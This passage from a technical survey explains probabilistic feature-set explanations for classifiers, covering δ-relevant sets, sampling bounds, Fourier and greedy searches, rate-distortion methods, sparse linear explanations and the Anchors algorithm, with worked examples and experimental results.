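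Minimum sets also have a simple form. Each feature gets a score that measures how far its actual value favours the decision. If the decision is 1, the score is the feature's weight when its value is 1 and minus the weight when its value is 0. If the decision is 0, the signs are reversed. Among all sets of k features, the k with the highest scores have the highest precision, and this precision never falls as k grows.

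A model with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and threshold 5 gives the input (1,0,0,1,1) a total of 6, so the decision is 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Fixed features | Score of the last one added | p(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1/4 |
| {1} | 5 | 1/2 |
| {1,3} | 3 | 7/8 |
| {1,3,4} | 2 | 1 |

At δ = 0.85, the minimum set is {1,3}. The next-best pair, {1,4}, has a precision of only 5/8.

This rule requires every feature to have the same probability of being 1. Suppose a model returns 1 if 3·x1 + 2·x2 is at least 5, which requires both features to be 1. Feature 1 equals 1 in 99% of cases, and feature 2 in 50%. At the input (1,1), feature 1 has the higher score, but fixing it gives a precision of 0.5, while fixing feature 2 gives 0.99. The paper leaves open how to find minimum sets efficiently in such cases.

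Computing the precision exactly is still hard. For the empty set and positive weights, the precision is the share of all combinations of weights whose total reaches t. Counting these combinations is a version of the knapsack problem and is #P-complete. Even deciding whether the minimum size is 0 is therefore hard, since this depends on whether the share reaches δ. The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits, because for small whole numbers a table of the possible totals gives the count quickly.

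### Slack in δ

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* avoids exact counting by allowing a slack ε in the threshold. An acceptable answer is a minimum δ*-relevant set for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. A bank that has promised customers a precision of at least δ can set the threshold to δ + ε/2 and the slack to ε/2, so that every permitted threshold is at least δ.

The algorithm works as follows.

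1. Draw δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Sort the features by score.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest k for which the top k features have an estimated precision of at least δ*. Estimate each precision from random completions.

Sampling cannot show whether a precision is above the threshold when the two are very close. The first step therefore draws the threshold at random, which makes it unlikely to fall very close to any of the few precisions that the search has to check. For n features and a chance η of returning a wrong set, the running time is about n/(ε²·η²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

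*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* reports no experiments and acknowledges that 500 features with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01 already require a lot of computation. The binary search takes about nine steps, and each step needs hundreds of millions of completions to estimate a precision to within about 0.0001.

Some users may accept a set that is no larger than the minimum at δ and has a precision of at least δ − 0.1. For them, the same binary search can use the previous section's test with a probability gap. About 1,400 completions per step then keep the total chance of error below 1%, by Hoeffding's inequality. The full algorithm also returns the exact threshold for which its set is a minimum.

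Relaxing δ can make the explanation much smaller. Suppose a linear model returns 1 if feature 1 is 1 and at least k of 10,000 other features are 1, where random values reach k 95% of the time. For the input where every feature is 1, feature 1 alone has a precision of 0.95, but reaching 0.99 takes about 70 features. The paper proves that the ratio between the two sizes can grow almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

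### Guarantees for the average input

Another way to make the problem easier, besides restricting the model, is to allow poor explanations for some inputs. In *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) explain randomly drawn inputs to a black box, a model that an algorithm can only query. Their algorithm relies on a decision tree that approximates the model. The full tree may be far too large to write down, so the algorithm computes only the path that the input follows, and the features tested on that path form the explanation.

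Blanc, Lange and Tan bound the size of their explanations by a polynomial in the model's average certificate complexity and in the inverses of two tolerances, one for the failure rate of each explanation and one for the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fall short. A certificate is a strict sufficient reason, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* defines average certificate complexity as the size of the smallest strict reason, averaged over all inputs. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) describe Blanc, Lange and Tan's explanations as larger and less precise than the original problem requires.

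The average size of a minimum reason can be much smaller than the worst case. For a classifier that returns 1 only if all 101 inputs are 1, the all-ones input has a minimum strict reason of 101 features. Every other input needs only one feature, a 0, so the average is almost exactly 1. An algorithm can meet an average guarantee on this classifier and still do badly on the only input classified as 1.

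For the majority vote with 101 inputs, every minimum strict reason has 51 features, so the average is also 51. At δ = 0.95, 16 features are enough, but the guarantee doesn't reflect this saving because it is relative to the size of strict reasons. It may even rule nothing out, since 51 squared is far more than the total of 101 features. The guarantee is strongest for models whose strict reasons are usually short, which are the models that least need a relaxation.

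### One feature set for the whole model

A larger change is to look for one feature set S that explains the whole model. The whole-model precision P(S) is the probability that the model makes the same decision on a random input x and on a second input z, drawn at random from the inputs that agree with x on S. It equals the ordinary precision of S averaged over all inputs x.

Bassan and colleagues prove that P(S) is monotone for every distribution, although the precision for a single decision is not. The features in S divide the inputs into cells, one for each combination of their values. Within a cell, x and z are independent draws from the same distribution. If each class c has a share q_c of the cell, the two inputs get the same class with probability Σ q_c². Adding a feature to S splits each cell into smaller ones, and each old share is a weighted average of the new shares. The square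 of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so P(S) cannot fall.

The table compares P(S) in the running example with the precision for the single decision at (1,1,1).

| Fixed features | p(S) at (1,1,1) | P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| {1} or {2} | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| {3} | 0.25 | 0.813 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0.625 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

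With monotonicity restored, one pass of deletion finds a subset-minimal set, as it does for strict reasons. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time, because an algorithm can compute P(S) by going through all pairs of leaves. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, it takes polynomial time for any model that classifies inputs efficiently, including neural networks. However, Bassan and colleagues show that the number of subset-minimal sets can grow almost as fast as 2^n.

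### Supermodularity and the greedy method

If the features are independent, P(S) is also supermodular, which means that a feature's contribution never shrinks as other features are added to S. In the running example, adding feature 1 raises P(S) by 0.031 when no other feature is fixed, by 0.063 when feature 2 is fixed and by 0.125 when both other features are fixed. This can fail when the features are dependent. If feature 2 always equals feature 1 and the model returns feature 1, adding feature 1 to the empty set raises P(S), but adding it to {2} leaves P(S) unchanged.

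Bassan and colleagues use this property to get close to the minimum size. Their greedy method starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises P(S) most, until P(S) reaches δ. For a fixed dataset and independent features, they prove that the resulting set is at most a constant factor larger than the minimum. The constant depends on the dataset and on how much a feature's contribution grows as other features are added. For single decisions, the hardness results in the previous section rule out any such guarantee unless P = NP.

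A greedy search can do poorly when a feature contributes much more once other features are fixed. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, fixing either feature alone leaves P(S) at 1/2, while fixing both raises it to 1. The search therefore cannot distinguish these two features from irrelevant ones at its first step.

Relying on a fixed dataset is another weakness. Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space. When S contains many features, most rows share their values on S with no other row, so they count as fully explained regardless of how the model classifies other inputs.

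### A search based on Fourier coefficients

Koriche and Bounia therefore work with the whole input space. They assume that the features are independent and that each has finitely many possible values, all with positive probability. They fix the maximum size k instead of δ and look for the set of at most k features with the highest P(S).

Their method writes the two decisions as +1 and −1 and expands the classifier into a Fourier series. With binary features, the series has one coefficient for each set of features, which measures how much the decision depends on that combination. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1. If E(S) is the sum of the squares for all sets contained in S, including the empty set, then

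P(S) = (1 + E(S)) / 2.

In the running example, the squared coefficient is 9/16 for {3} and 1/16 for each of the other seven sets. This gives E({1,3}) = 12/16 and P({1,3}) = 0.875, as in the table. The formula also explains supermodularity, because adding a feature to S adds the squared coefficients of all sets made up of that feature and members of S, and a larger S has more such sets.

The algorithm has three stages.

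1. Find the large coefficients without computing them all. The algorithm divides the coefficients into groups, estimates each group's sum of squares by querying the model, drops groups with small sums and divides the rest further. Because all the squares add up to 1, only a limited number of groups can survive.
2. Drop every feature whose coefficients, counting only those for sets of at most k features, have a small sum of squares. For k = 3 and an accuracy of ε = 0.35, at most 202 features remain, however many the model has.
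3. Try all sets of up to k remaining features and return the best.

With probability at least 1 − η, the result is within ε of the highest possible P(S). If each feature has at most c values, the running time is polynomial in n, (ck/ε)^k and log(1/η). The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, c and 1/ε, although the corresponding problem for single decisions is unlikely to be.

Koriche and Bounia first tested the algorithm on artificial classifiers designed to mislead a greedy search. In one, the output is 1 if a decoy feature is 1, and otherwise depends on whether the number of ones among several hidden features is odd or even. Adding the decoy alone raises P(S) from 0.625 to 0.75, and P(S) rises no further until the set contains all the hidden features. The Fourier method found the full set in all 40 runs. The greedy method stopped at 0.75 in 28 of the 30 runs with k of 3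 or more.

They then trained small neural networks on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features, each converted to a yes-or-no test. The table shows the best three features for five of these networks and how often each method found the best set in 30 runs with k from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Best three features | P(S) | Fourier | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | clump thickness, cell shape uniformity, bland chromatin | 0.861 | 30 | 25 |
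| Tic-tac-toe | centre, top-left and bottom-left squares | 0.674 | 30 | 21 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | over 31, under 25, more than two prior offences | 0.862 | 30 | 26 |
| Mushroom | odour, gill size, stalk surface above the ring | 0.765 | 24 | 17 |
| Credit-G (loans) | checking account, loan duration, savings | 0.753 | 24 | 21 |

Across all nine datasets, the Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. Even when it missed the best set, the greedy method's P(S) was at most 0.018 below the best, compared with 0.004 for the Fourier method. At k = 5, the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five networks in the table, and the greedy method took less than a second. The extra time seems worthwhile mainly when a model depends on combinations of features that have little effect on their own.

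The formal guarantee contributes little to these results. With two classes, P(S) always lies between 0.5 and 1, so an accuracy of 0.35 covers most of that range. Koriche and Bounia also used a hundredth of the samples that their proof requires. They scored both methods against the best sets, which they could find by brute force because the datasets were small. With about 60 features, a run takes several hours, and the second stage may remove every feature.

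### Single decisions under a whole-model set

A whole-model set is a list of features without values. The set for the loan model shows that its decisions depend mostly on the checking account, the loan's duration and savings, but it doesn't show which values lead to approval. To explain one applicant's result, a user has to fill in that applicant's values and check how the model classifies other applicants with the same values.

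The average can also be high even when the set explains some decisions badly. In the running example, {3} has a whole-model precision of 0.813, but its precision at the input (1,1,1) is 0.25. For the classifier that approves 97% of applications, the empty set has a whole-model precision of 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.94. The empty set therefore passes at δ = 0.94, although its precision for a rejected applicant is 0.03.

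With two classes, P(S) limits how common such cases can be. If the rarer decision has a share q of a cell, two random inputs from that cell get different decisions with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q because q is at most 1/2. So when P(S) is 0.95, at most 5% of inputs get the rarer decision in their cell. But these people get a different result from most others with the same listed features, and they may be the most likely to ask for an explanation.

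## Finding δ-relevant sets for actual networks

To explain a single decision of a trained network, users have to use methods that can't guarantee a set close to the minimum size. Some of these methods guarantee the set's precision, apart from a small, known chance of error. Others don't guarantee precision either, so users have to test the sets afterwards.

### Deletion with a sampled test

The simplest method is the deletion algorithm with sampling in place of the verifier. It frees one feature, draws N random completions of the remaining set, and leaves the feature free if the share that keeps the decision is at least δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share differs from the true precision by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²N). Setting that probability to the estimation error η gives

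N = ln(2/η) / (2ε²).

To know p(S) within 0.01 with η = 0.05, the test needs about 18,450 completions, whatever the size of the network.

If δ = 0.95, the failure rate is 0.05. The estimation error η can also be 0.05, but it is the chance that the sample misjudged the set by more than 0.01. Drawing more completions reduces η but doesn't change the failure rate. Lowering η from 0.05 to 0.0005 takes only 2.25 times as many completions.

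Deletion on a 784-pixel image runs 784 tests, and a single error can invalidate the result. To keep the chance of any error in the whole run below 0.05, each test is allowed an error probability of only 0.05/784. The formula then requires about 51,800 completions per test, or some 40 million network evaluations in all. A computer that classifies 100,000 images a second would need nearly seven minutes.

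Smaller samples are risky because the algorithm keeps sets that pass by chance. A set with a precision of 0.93 passes a 1,000-sample test at δ = 0.95 less than 1% of the time, but a run with hundreds of such borderline tests will probably accept at least one. A faster solution is to search with small samples and then test the final set once, on 18,450 fresh completions. Errors in the search can still make the set too large or cause it to fail the final test, but a set whose precision is more than 0.01 below δ passes that test at most 5% of the time.

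Both versions guarantee, with probability at least 0.95, that the precision is at least δ − 0.01, but they guarantee nothing about the size of the set. When freeing a feature brings the precision close to δ, the sampled test may pass or fail, so the result may not even be locally minimal. Deletion can also stop at a large set when a much smaller one passes.

The tolerance has to be small compared with the allowed failure rate. At δ = 0.999, a tolerance of 0.01 would let through sets that fail eleven times as often as the user allowed. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the least favourable case, requires 7.4 million completions for a tolerance of 0.0005. But if 3,000 random completions all keep the decision, they are enough to show with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.999.

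Sampling gives a provable guarantee about the precision of a δ-relevant set, and this guarantee fails with probability η. Bassan and colleagues object that sampling-based methods have no provable guarantee that their sets are sufficient, but this is true only of strict sufficiency.

### Counting the completions of a binarized network

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents a deletion tool that can test sets by sampling or by approximate model counting. The tool can start from a strict reason instead of the full set. On the paper's digit images, a strict reason has fewer than 30 pixels on average. With 30 tests instead of 784, sampling to within 0.01 takes about a million network evaluations instead of 40 million. The tool tries deleting features in order, starting with those that seem least important in a preliminary round of sampling.

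This shortcut requires a strict reason that holds for every completion the test might draw. The strict reasons that verifiers find for larger image networks usually hold only for small changes to each pixel, so their precision may be below 1 when the free pixels vary over their whole range.

Model counting requires a network that can be written as a logical formula. In a binarized network, all inputs and weights are −1 or 1, and each hidden neuron returns 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. Each neuron therefore becomes a linear constraint on two-valued variables. Izza and colleagues add constraints that fix the chosen pixels and require the explained class to win. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to a completion that keeps the decision, so p(S) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m, where m is the number of free pixels.

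With 750 free pixels, no program can list all the assignments. Approximate counters such as ApproxMC, which the tool uses, estimate their number as follows.

1. Pick a random selection of variables and require the number of ones among them to be even, or odd. This removes about half of the satisfying assignments.
2. Add more constraints of this kind until few enough assignments remain for a solver to list them.
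3. Double the count once for each added constraint. If 60 assignments remain after 740 constraints, the estimate is 60 × 2^740.
4. Repeat with new random constraints and take the median.

The counter's estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, except with a probability that the user sets. Izza and colleagues describe this as a stronger guarantee than sampling's fixed margin of ±ε, but the two differ little at high precision. For a true precision of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, both estimates can be as low as 0.980. The relative guarantee would help far more if the tool counted the completions that fail. Even with ε = 0.5, the estimate for a failure rate of 0.01 would lie between 0.0067 and 0.015.

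Izza and colleagues tested the counting method on seven binarized networks, each trained to tell two MNIST digits apart in black-and-white images. They explained 100 decisions per network at δ = 0.99. The table shows average sizes in pixels and average times.

| Digits | Strict reason | δ = 0.99 | Time for δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 s |
| 1 or 6 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 126 s |
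| 1 or 8 | 29.3 | 12.5 | 150 s |
| 2 or 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 s |
| 2 or 8 | 29.6 | 12.6 | 169 s |
| 3 or 8 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 118 s |
| 4 or 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 88 s |

Allowing one completion in a hundred to fail made the explanations 35% to 65% shorter than the strict reasons. But finding a strict reason took about half a second, and finding a shorter explanation took 60 to 700 times as long. On the first network, 11 of the 100 runs hit a time limit. The difference in running time fits the complexity results for the two kinds of test.

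A search that starts from one strict reason can only return a subset of it, so it might miss a smaller set that includes other pixels. Izza and colleagues also started from larger sets that combined several strict reasons, averaging 28 to 48 pixels. The sets they found this way were about the same size on five networks and up to 2.6 pixels larger on the other two, so starting from one strict reason seems to do little harm here.

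They used the sampling test for random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. On 17 datasets at δ = 0.95, it took between 0.1 and 6.6 seconds on average. The reduction in explanation size varied widely. On ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, the average fell from 21.5 features to 2.9. On a dataset where the label depends on whether the number of ones among several bits is odd or even, it fell only from 6.8 to 6.4, because freeing any one of those bits makes both labels equally likely.

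Sampling also seems to make the sets only slightly larger. On the decision trees from the earlier experiments, where a solver can find the minimum size, the sampled version's sets averaged at most 0.2 features more than the minimum at δ = 0.90. There is no such check for the binarized networks, because nobody computed their minimum sets.

### Rate-distortion explanations

Deletion changes one feature at a time. Rate-distortion explanations adjust all the features at once by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, and they work on ordinary image classifiers. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, measure how much random completions change the network's score Φ, instead of how often they change its decision. The expected distortion of a set S is

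D(S) = ½ · E[(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where y is a random completion of S. The name comes from the theory of data compression. The fixed features are a compressed description of the input, and the distortion measures what the compression loses.

If the score is always 0 or 1, then D(S) = (1 − p(S))/2, so a set is 0.95-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most 0.025. For graded scores, the distortion only gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the network returns 1 when the score is at least 0.5, and the explained input scores 0.9. A completion can change the decision only if its score differs from 0.9 by more than 0.4, so the failure rate is at most 2·D(S)/0.4². A distortion of 0.004 therefore guarantees a precision of at least 0.95.

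To make gradient descent possible, Macdonald and colleagues replace the set with a weight s between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature with weight s takes the value s·x + (1 − s)·n, where x is its original value and n is random. A weight of 1 fixes the feature and a weight of 0 frees it. In between, the network receives a blend: for an original value of 0.8, a random value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.3, it receives 0.38. The method minimises

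D(s) + λ · (sum of the weights),

where a larger λ favours shorter explanations.

Each step of the descent needs the distortion, which depends only on the mean and variance of the network's output:

D(s) = ½ · (Φ(x) − mean)² + ½ · variance.

Macdonald and colleagues approximate both with a technique called assumed density filtering. It carries a normal distribution through the network layer by layer.

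1. Compute the mean and covariance of the randomised input from the weights s.
2. Pass them through the layer's linear part. This step is exact.
3. Compute the mean after the ReLU. If a neuron's input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of its output is σ·f(μ/σ) + μ·F(μ/σ), where f is the standard normal density and F its cumulative distribution. A similar formula gives the variance.
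4. Treat the result as normal again and go on to the next layer.

The last step introduces an error at every layer. For an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. A ReLU never returns a negative number, but a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation puts about a quarter of its probability below zero.

Correlations between neurons cause a second error. No formula is known for the covariances after a ReLU, so one version of the method ignores them and another approximates them with a low-rank matrix. Ignoring them can make the estimated variance too large or too small. For example, if two neurons' outputs always equal each other and each has variance 1, their difference has variance 0 and their sum has variance 4, but the version that ignores covariances assigns both a variance of 2.

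Since the errors can go either way, the computed distortion is not an upper limit on the true one, and the method does not certify any precision. It doesn't certify a size either, because gradient descent may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Getting an actual set also requires rounding the weights, which changes the distortion again. The experiments also explained the winning class's raw score, before the network compares the classes, and that score can stay constant while another class's score rises above it.

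Macdonald and colleagues therefore tested the method experimentally. They used a convolutional network with 99% accuracy on MNIST and a much larger one, VGG-16, for STL-10, a collection of colour photographs. For 50 images from each collection, they started with random pixels and restored the original ones in order of importance, measuring how quickly the score returned to its original value. On MNIST, the score recovered faster with their method than with any other they compared, including the widely used tools LIME and SHAP. On the photographs, it recovered fastest with their method for the first few pixels, but other methods did better as more pixels were restored. They had tuned the settings on a single image from each collection.

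A user can add the missing precision guarantee by sampling. Sorting the pixels by weight gives a sequence of nested sets, from the empty set to all 784. A binary search for a short passing set takes about ten tests. With an estimation error of 0.05 for the whole search and a tolerance of 0.01, each test needs about 30,000 completions. The search therefore needs about 300,000 network evaluations, compared with 40 million for full deletion. Precision is not monotone, so the search may miss a shorter passing set in the sequence, but the set it returns has passed its test.

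### Later versions of the rate-distortion method

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the normal approximation with an estimate of the distortion averaged over random samples. The method therefore applies to any differentiable model and needs no formulas for its layers. This removes the systematic error, but the optimisation still has no guarantee.

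They also propose measuring distortion in the class probabilities instead of the raw score. If another class overtakes the explained one, the explained class's probability falls even when its raw score does not, so this measure is closer to precision. Another variant treats each weight as the probability of fixing the feature. Each sample then fixes an actual set of features instead of blending original and random values.

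Kolek and colleagues suggest filling in the free pixels with a generative network trained to complete partial images, so that the completions don't look like static. This conditions the free pixels on the fixed ones.

The features can be wavelets instead of pixels. Wavelets are small patterns of different sizes and positions that add up to the photograph, and only a few are needed to describe smooth areas and edges. CartoonX, a version of the method that selects wavelets, returns a simplified picture that resembles a cartoon of the relevant parts. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows how these pictures can suggest what a network responded to when it misclassified an image. The method can also compare how important the magnitude and phase of a sound's frequencies are to an instrument classifier.

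*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* trains a network to output a small sufficient set of features along with each prediction, so explaining a new prediction requires no search. But training doesn't guarantee that the sets are sufficient, so a user who needs a stated precision still has to test each one.

### Sparse linear explanations

A feature set shows which features matter, but not how much or in which direction. Koriche and colleagues therefore use linear functions with at most k non-zero weights as explanations. For example, a customer's interest rate of 8% might consist of 11 points for a short credit history minus 3 for a low debt ratio. The method treats the model as a black box.

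Code the features and the two decisions as −1 and +1, and let w·z be the weighted sum of an input z's features. The explanation must reproduce the decision at the explained input exactly, so that w·x = f(x). Koriche and colleagues call this anchoring. They measure two errors:

- The relevance error is the share of inputs that get a different decision, among those with the same weighted sum as x.
- The fidelity error is the average of ¼·(w·z − f(z))² over all random inputs.

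The relevance error is what a reader cares about, but it is hard to compute and to minimise, because changing the weights also changes which inputs count. The fidelity error always covers the same inputs, so an algorithm can minimise it on a fixed sample. Under the distance-weighted distribution, where σ sets how close the draws stay to x, Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

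The proof uses the fact that the linear function predicts f(x) for every input with the same weighted sum as x. If the model gives such an input the other decision, that input contributes an error of 1 to the average. These inputs include all completions of the k features with non-zero weights. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so the completions have a total probability of at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. The error among the matching inputs is therefore at most the overall error divided by this probability.

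The same argument works if we count only the completions, so the bound also limits the failure rate of the feature set itself. A linear explanation with a low enough fidelity error therefore yields a δ-relevant set. The table shows how low the error has to be for k = 5.

| σ | Factor | Fidelity error that guarantees δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.027 |
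| 3 | 1.3 | 0.039 |

Koriche and colleagues give two algorithms for minimising the fidelity error on a sample of queries. The first is an integer program. Each feature has a weight between −1 and 1 and an on/off variable that forces the weight to 0 when it is off. At most k of these variables may be on. A solver searches the combinations, discarding groups that cannot contain the best one. If it finishes, the result is the best explanation for that sample. With a limit of 120 seconds, it finished for every input with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of 60 inputs with 149 or more.

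The second algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, is much faster.

1. Start with the whole prediction on a constant term and no weight on any feature.
2. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the fidelity error fastest.
3. Replace the result with the nearest set of weights that is anchored and has at most k non-zero entries. A greedy procedure finds it exactly.
4. Repeat the last two steps. The experiments used 5,000 repetitions.

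This took at most 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor, even with 1,652 features. Its fidelity error could in theory exceed the best value by a factor of about 500 at k = 5 and σ = 1, but the two algorithms agreed to three decimal places on 12 of 16 datasets and differed by at most 6% on the others.

### How the linear explanations compare with LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues trained small neural networks on eight classification and eight regression datasets, and explained ten decisions from each with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 queries. They compared their algorithms with two established tools, LIME and MAPLE. LIME fits a linear function to random variations of the input, weighting nearby ones more heavily. MAPLE is similar but uses a random forest to determine which inputs count as near.

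The table gives averages for the classification datasets. The bound is the fidelity error of the integer program's explanation multiplied by 4.8.

| Dataset | Features | Bound on relevance error | Measured, integer program | Measured, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.51 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.51 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Postoperative | 23 | 0.67 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Heart Disease | 37 | 0.78 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
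| Adult | 42 | 0.73 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | above 1 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Speed Dating | 180 | 1.00 | 0.196 | 0.257 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.61 | 0.102 | 0.133 |

The explanations are far more precise than the bound guarantees. On Credit Approval, the bound allows about half the matching inputs to get a different decision, but fewer than one in a hundred do. On Nomao and Speed Dating, the bound rules out almost nothing. The user sets the size of the explanation, so the method guarantees it, but in these experiments the theorem guarantees almost nothing useful about the precision. The average measured error is below 0.05 only on Credit Approval.

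The theoretical bound on sample size is just as conservative. For 100 features, k = 5 and η = 0.05, it requires about 2.9 million queries to estimate the fidelity error to within 0.1. In the experiments, with 5,000 queries, the average estimates were within 0.005 of values measured on new samples. Testing the five chosen features directly would give the user a much better guarantee than the bound. Drawing 18,450 new completions of those features gives the failure rate to within 0.01 and takes less than four times as many queries as the search did.

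LIME had a higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, although its fidelity error was often lower. On COMPAS, its fidelity error on the sample was 0.094, compared with 0.104 for the integer program. LIME can fit the neighbourhood better because it doesn't have to match the model's output at the explained input x, and it failed to match it in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, its value at x was off by more than 1, half the distance between the two classes.

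Fitted weights rarely cancel out exactly, so the inputs with the same weighted sum as x are usually the completions of the chosen features. The comparison therefore depends mostly on which features each method picks. LIME selects features with a large effect in either direction, including some that count against the decision, and fixing those lowers the precision. Anchoring favours features that support the decision, which probably explains much of the difference.

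On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their algorithms had a lower relevance error with 100 queries than LIME had with 100,000. MAPLE failed to match the model's output at x in 84% of cases. It also does not limit the number of features in an explanation, and on the dataset with 1,652 features, its explanations used 598 on average.

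## The Anchors algorithm and how close it comes

The Anchors algorithm searches for explanations that closely resemble δ-relevant sets, although it appeared a year before their formal definition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it in *Anchors* (2018) for any classifier that a program can query, including models of text and images. An anchor is a rule such as "if a review contains the words 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts a positive sentiment". The input being explained, x, must satisfy the rule, and a random input that satisfies it must get the same decision as x with probability at least 0.95.

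That probability is the precision p(A) of the rule A. The algorithm can only estimate it, so the formal requirement is

Pr[ p(A) ≥ δ ] ≥ 1 − η,

where δ is the required precision and η is the estimation error, normally 0.05. (Ribeiro and colleagues write τ for the first and δ for the second.) If several rules qualify, Anchors prefers the one with the largest coverage, which is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule.

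### Building a rule one condition at a time

Anchors works in the opposite direction to deletion.

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each rule on the shortlist by one more condition that x satisfies, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules from random completions and keep the ten best as the new shortlist.
4. Check which of these ten reach δ with enough confidence, and remember the one with the largest coverage.
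5. Return to step 2, but drop any new rule that covers no more than the best anchor so far. Stop when no rules are left.

Dropping rules in step 5 is safe because adding conditions to a rule cannot increase its coverage. The shortlist makes this a beam search. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe a greedy version that keeps a single rule, but it cannot undo a poor early choice.

Step 3 uses most of the queries. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each query to the model is a pull that wins if the completion keeps the decision. They use an existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval around each rule's estimated precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly picks the rule with the highest estimate and, from the remaining rules, the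 one with the highest upper limit. It draws one new completion for each and updates both intervals. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit.

The queries therefore go mainly to the rules that are hardest to tell apart, and a clearly bad rule uses few. In each round, the chosen rule's precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's with probability at least 0.95. This tolerance is wide compared with a failure rate of 0.05, but it only affects which rules stay on the shortlist. A rule must still pass step 4 before the algorithm can return it.

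In step 4, the algorithm keeps sampling until a rule's whole interval lies above or below δ. The number of samples needed depends on how close the rule is to the threshold. If 99% of the sampled completions keep the decision, about 120 samples are enough to put the lower limit above 0.95, ignoring the correction for checking repeatedly. If 96% do, it takes about 2,700. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

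### How Anchors draws completions

For tabular data, Anchors first divides numerical features into ranges, so a condition might be "28 < age ≤ 37". It then uses the row resampling described earlier, taking a random row from a dataset and overwriting the features in the rule.

For text, the conditions are words that must stay in place. In the published description, Anchors replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. Alibi's *Anchors*, the manual for a popular implementation, describes two alternatives, replacing words with a marker for an unknown word and using a language model to fill the gaps.

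For images, Anchors divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and pastes part of another picture over the free ones. Alibi can also fill each free patch with its average colour. Pictures made by pasting are often bizarre. Ribeiro and colleagues show some in which the dog is under water or has a human body, yet an image classifier labels them "beagle" with over 90% confidence. They warn that this distribution of pictures is unrealistic and that explanations of different images are not comparable.

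### Tests with simulated and real users

Ribeiro and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three tabular datasets: the Adult income data, loans from the LendingClub website and records of people released from prison. They computed anchors for one part of the data and checked them on another. Among the real test rows that matched an anchor, between 93.4% and 99.7% on average received the decision the anchor predicted, depending on the dataset and model. An anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of rows on average. Linear explanations from LIME, applied to every row, were right in 66% to 81% of cases.

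They then ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted a model's decisions on ten new rows from the Adult or prison data, first after browsing ten unexplained predictions, then after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other. The students also predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about each of two images, before and after seeing explanations. They were to answer only if very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know".

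The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct, with the percentage of cases that the students answered in brackets.

| Explanations seen | Adult | Prison data | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One from LIME | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
| One anchor | 100.0 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |
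| Two from LIME | 89.9 (78.5) | 72.9 (63.1) | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 (62.3) | 95.8 (45.4) | – | – |

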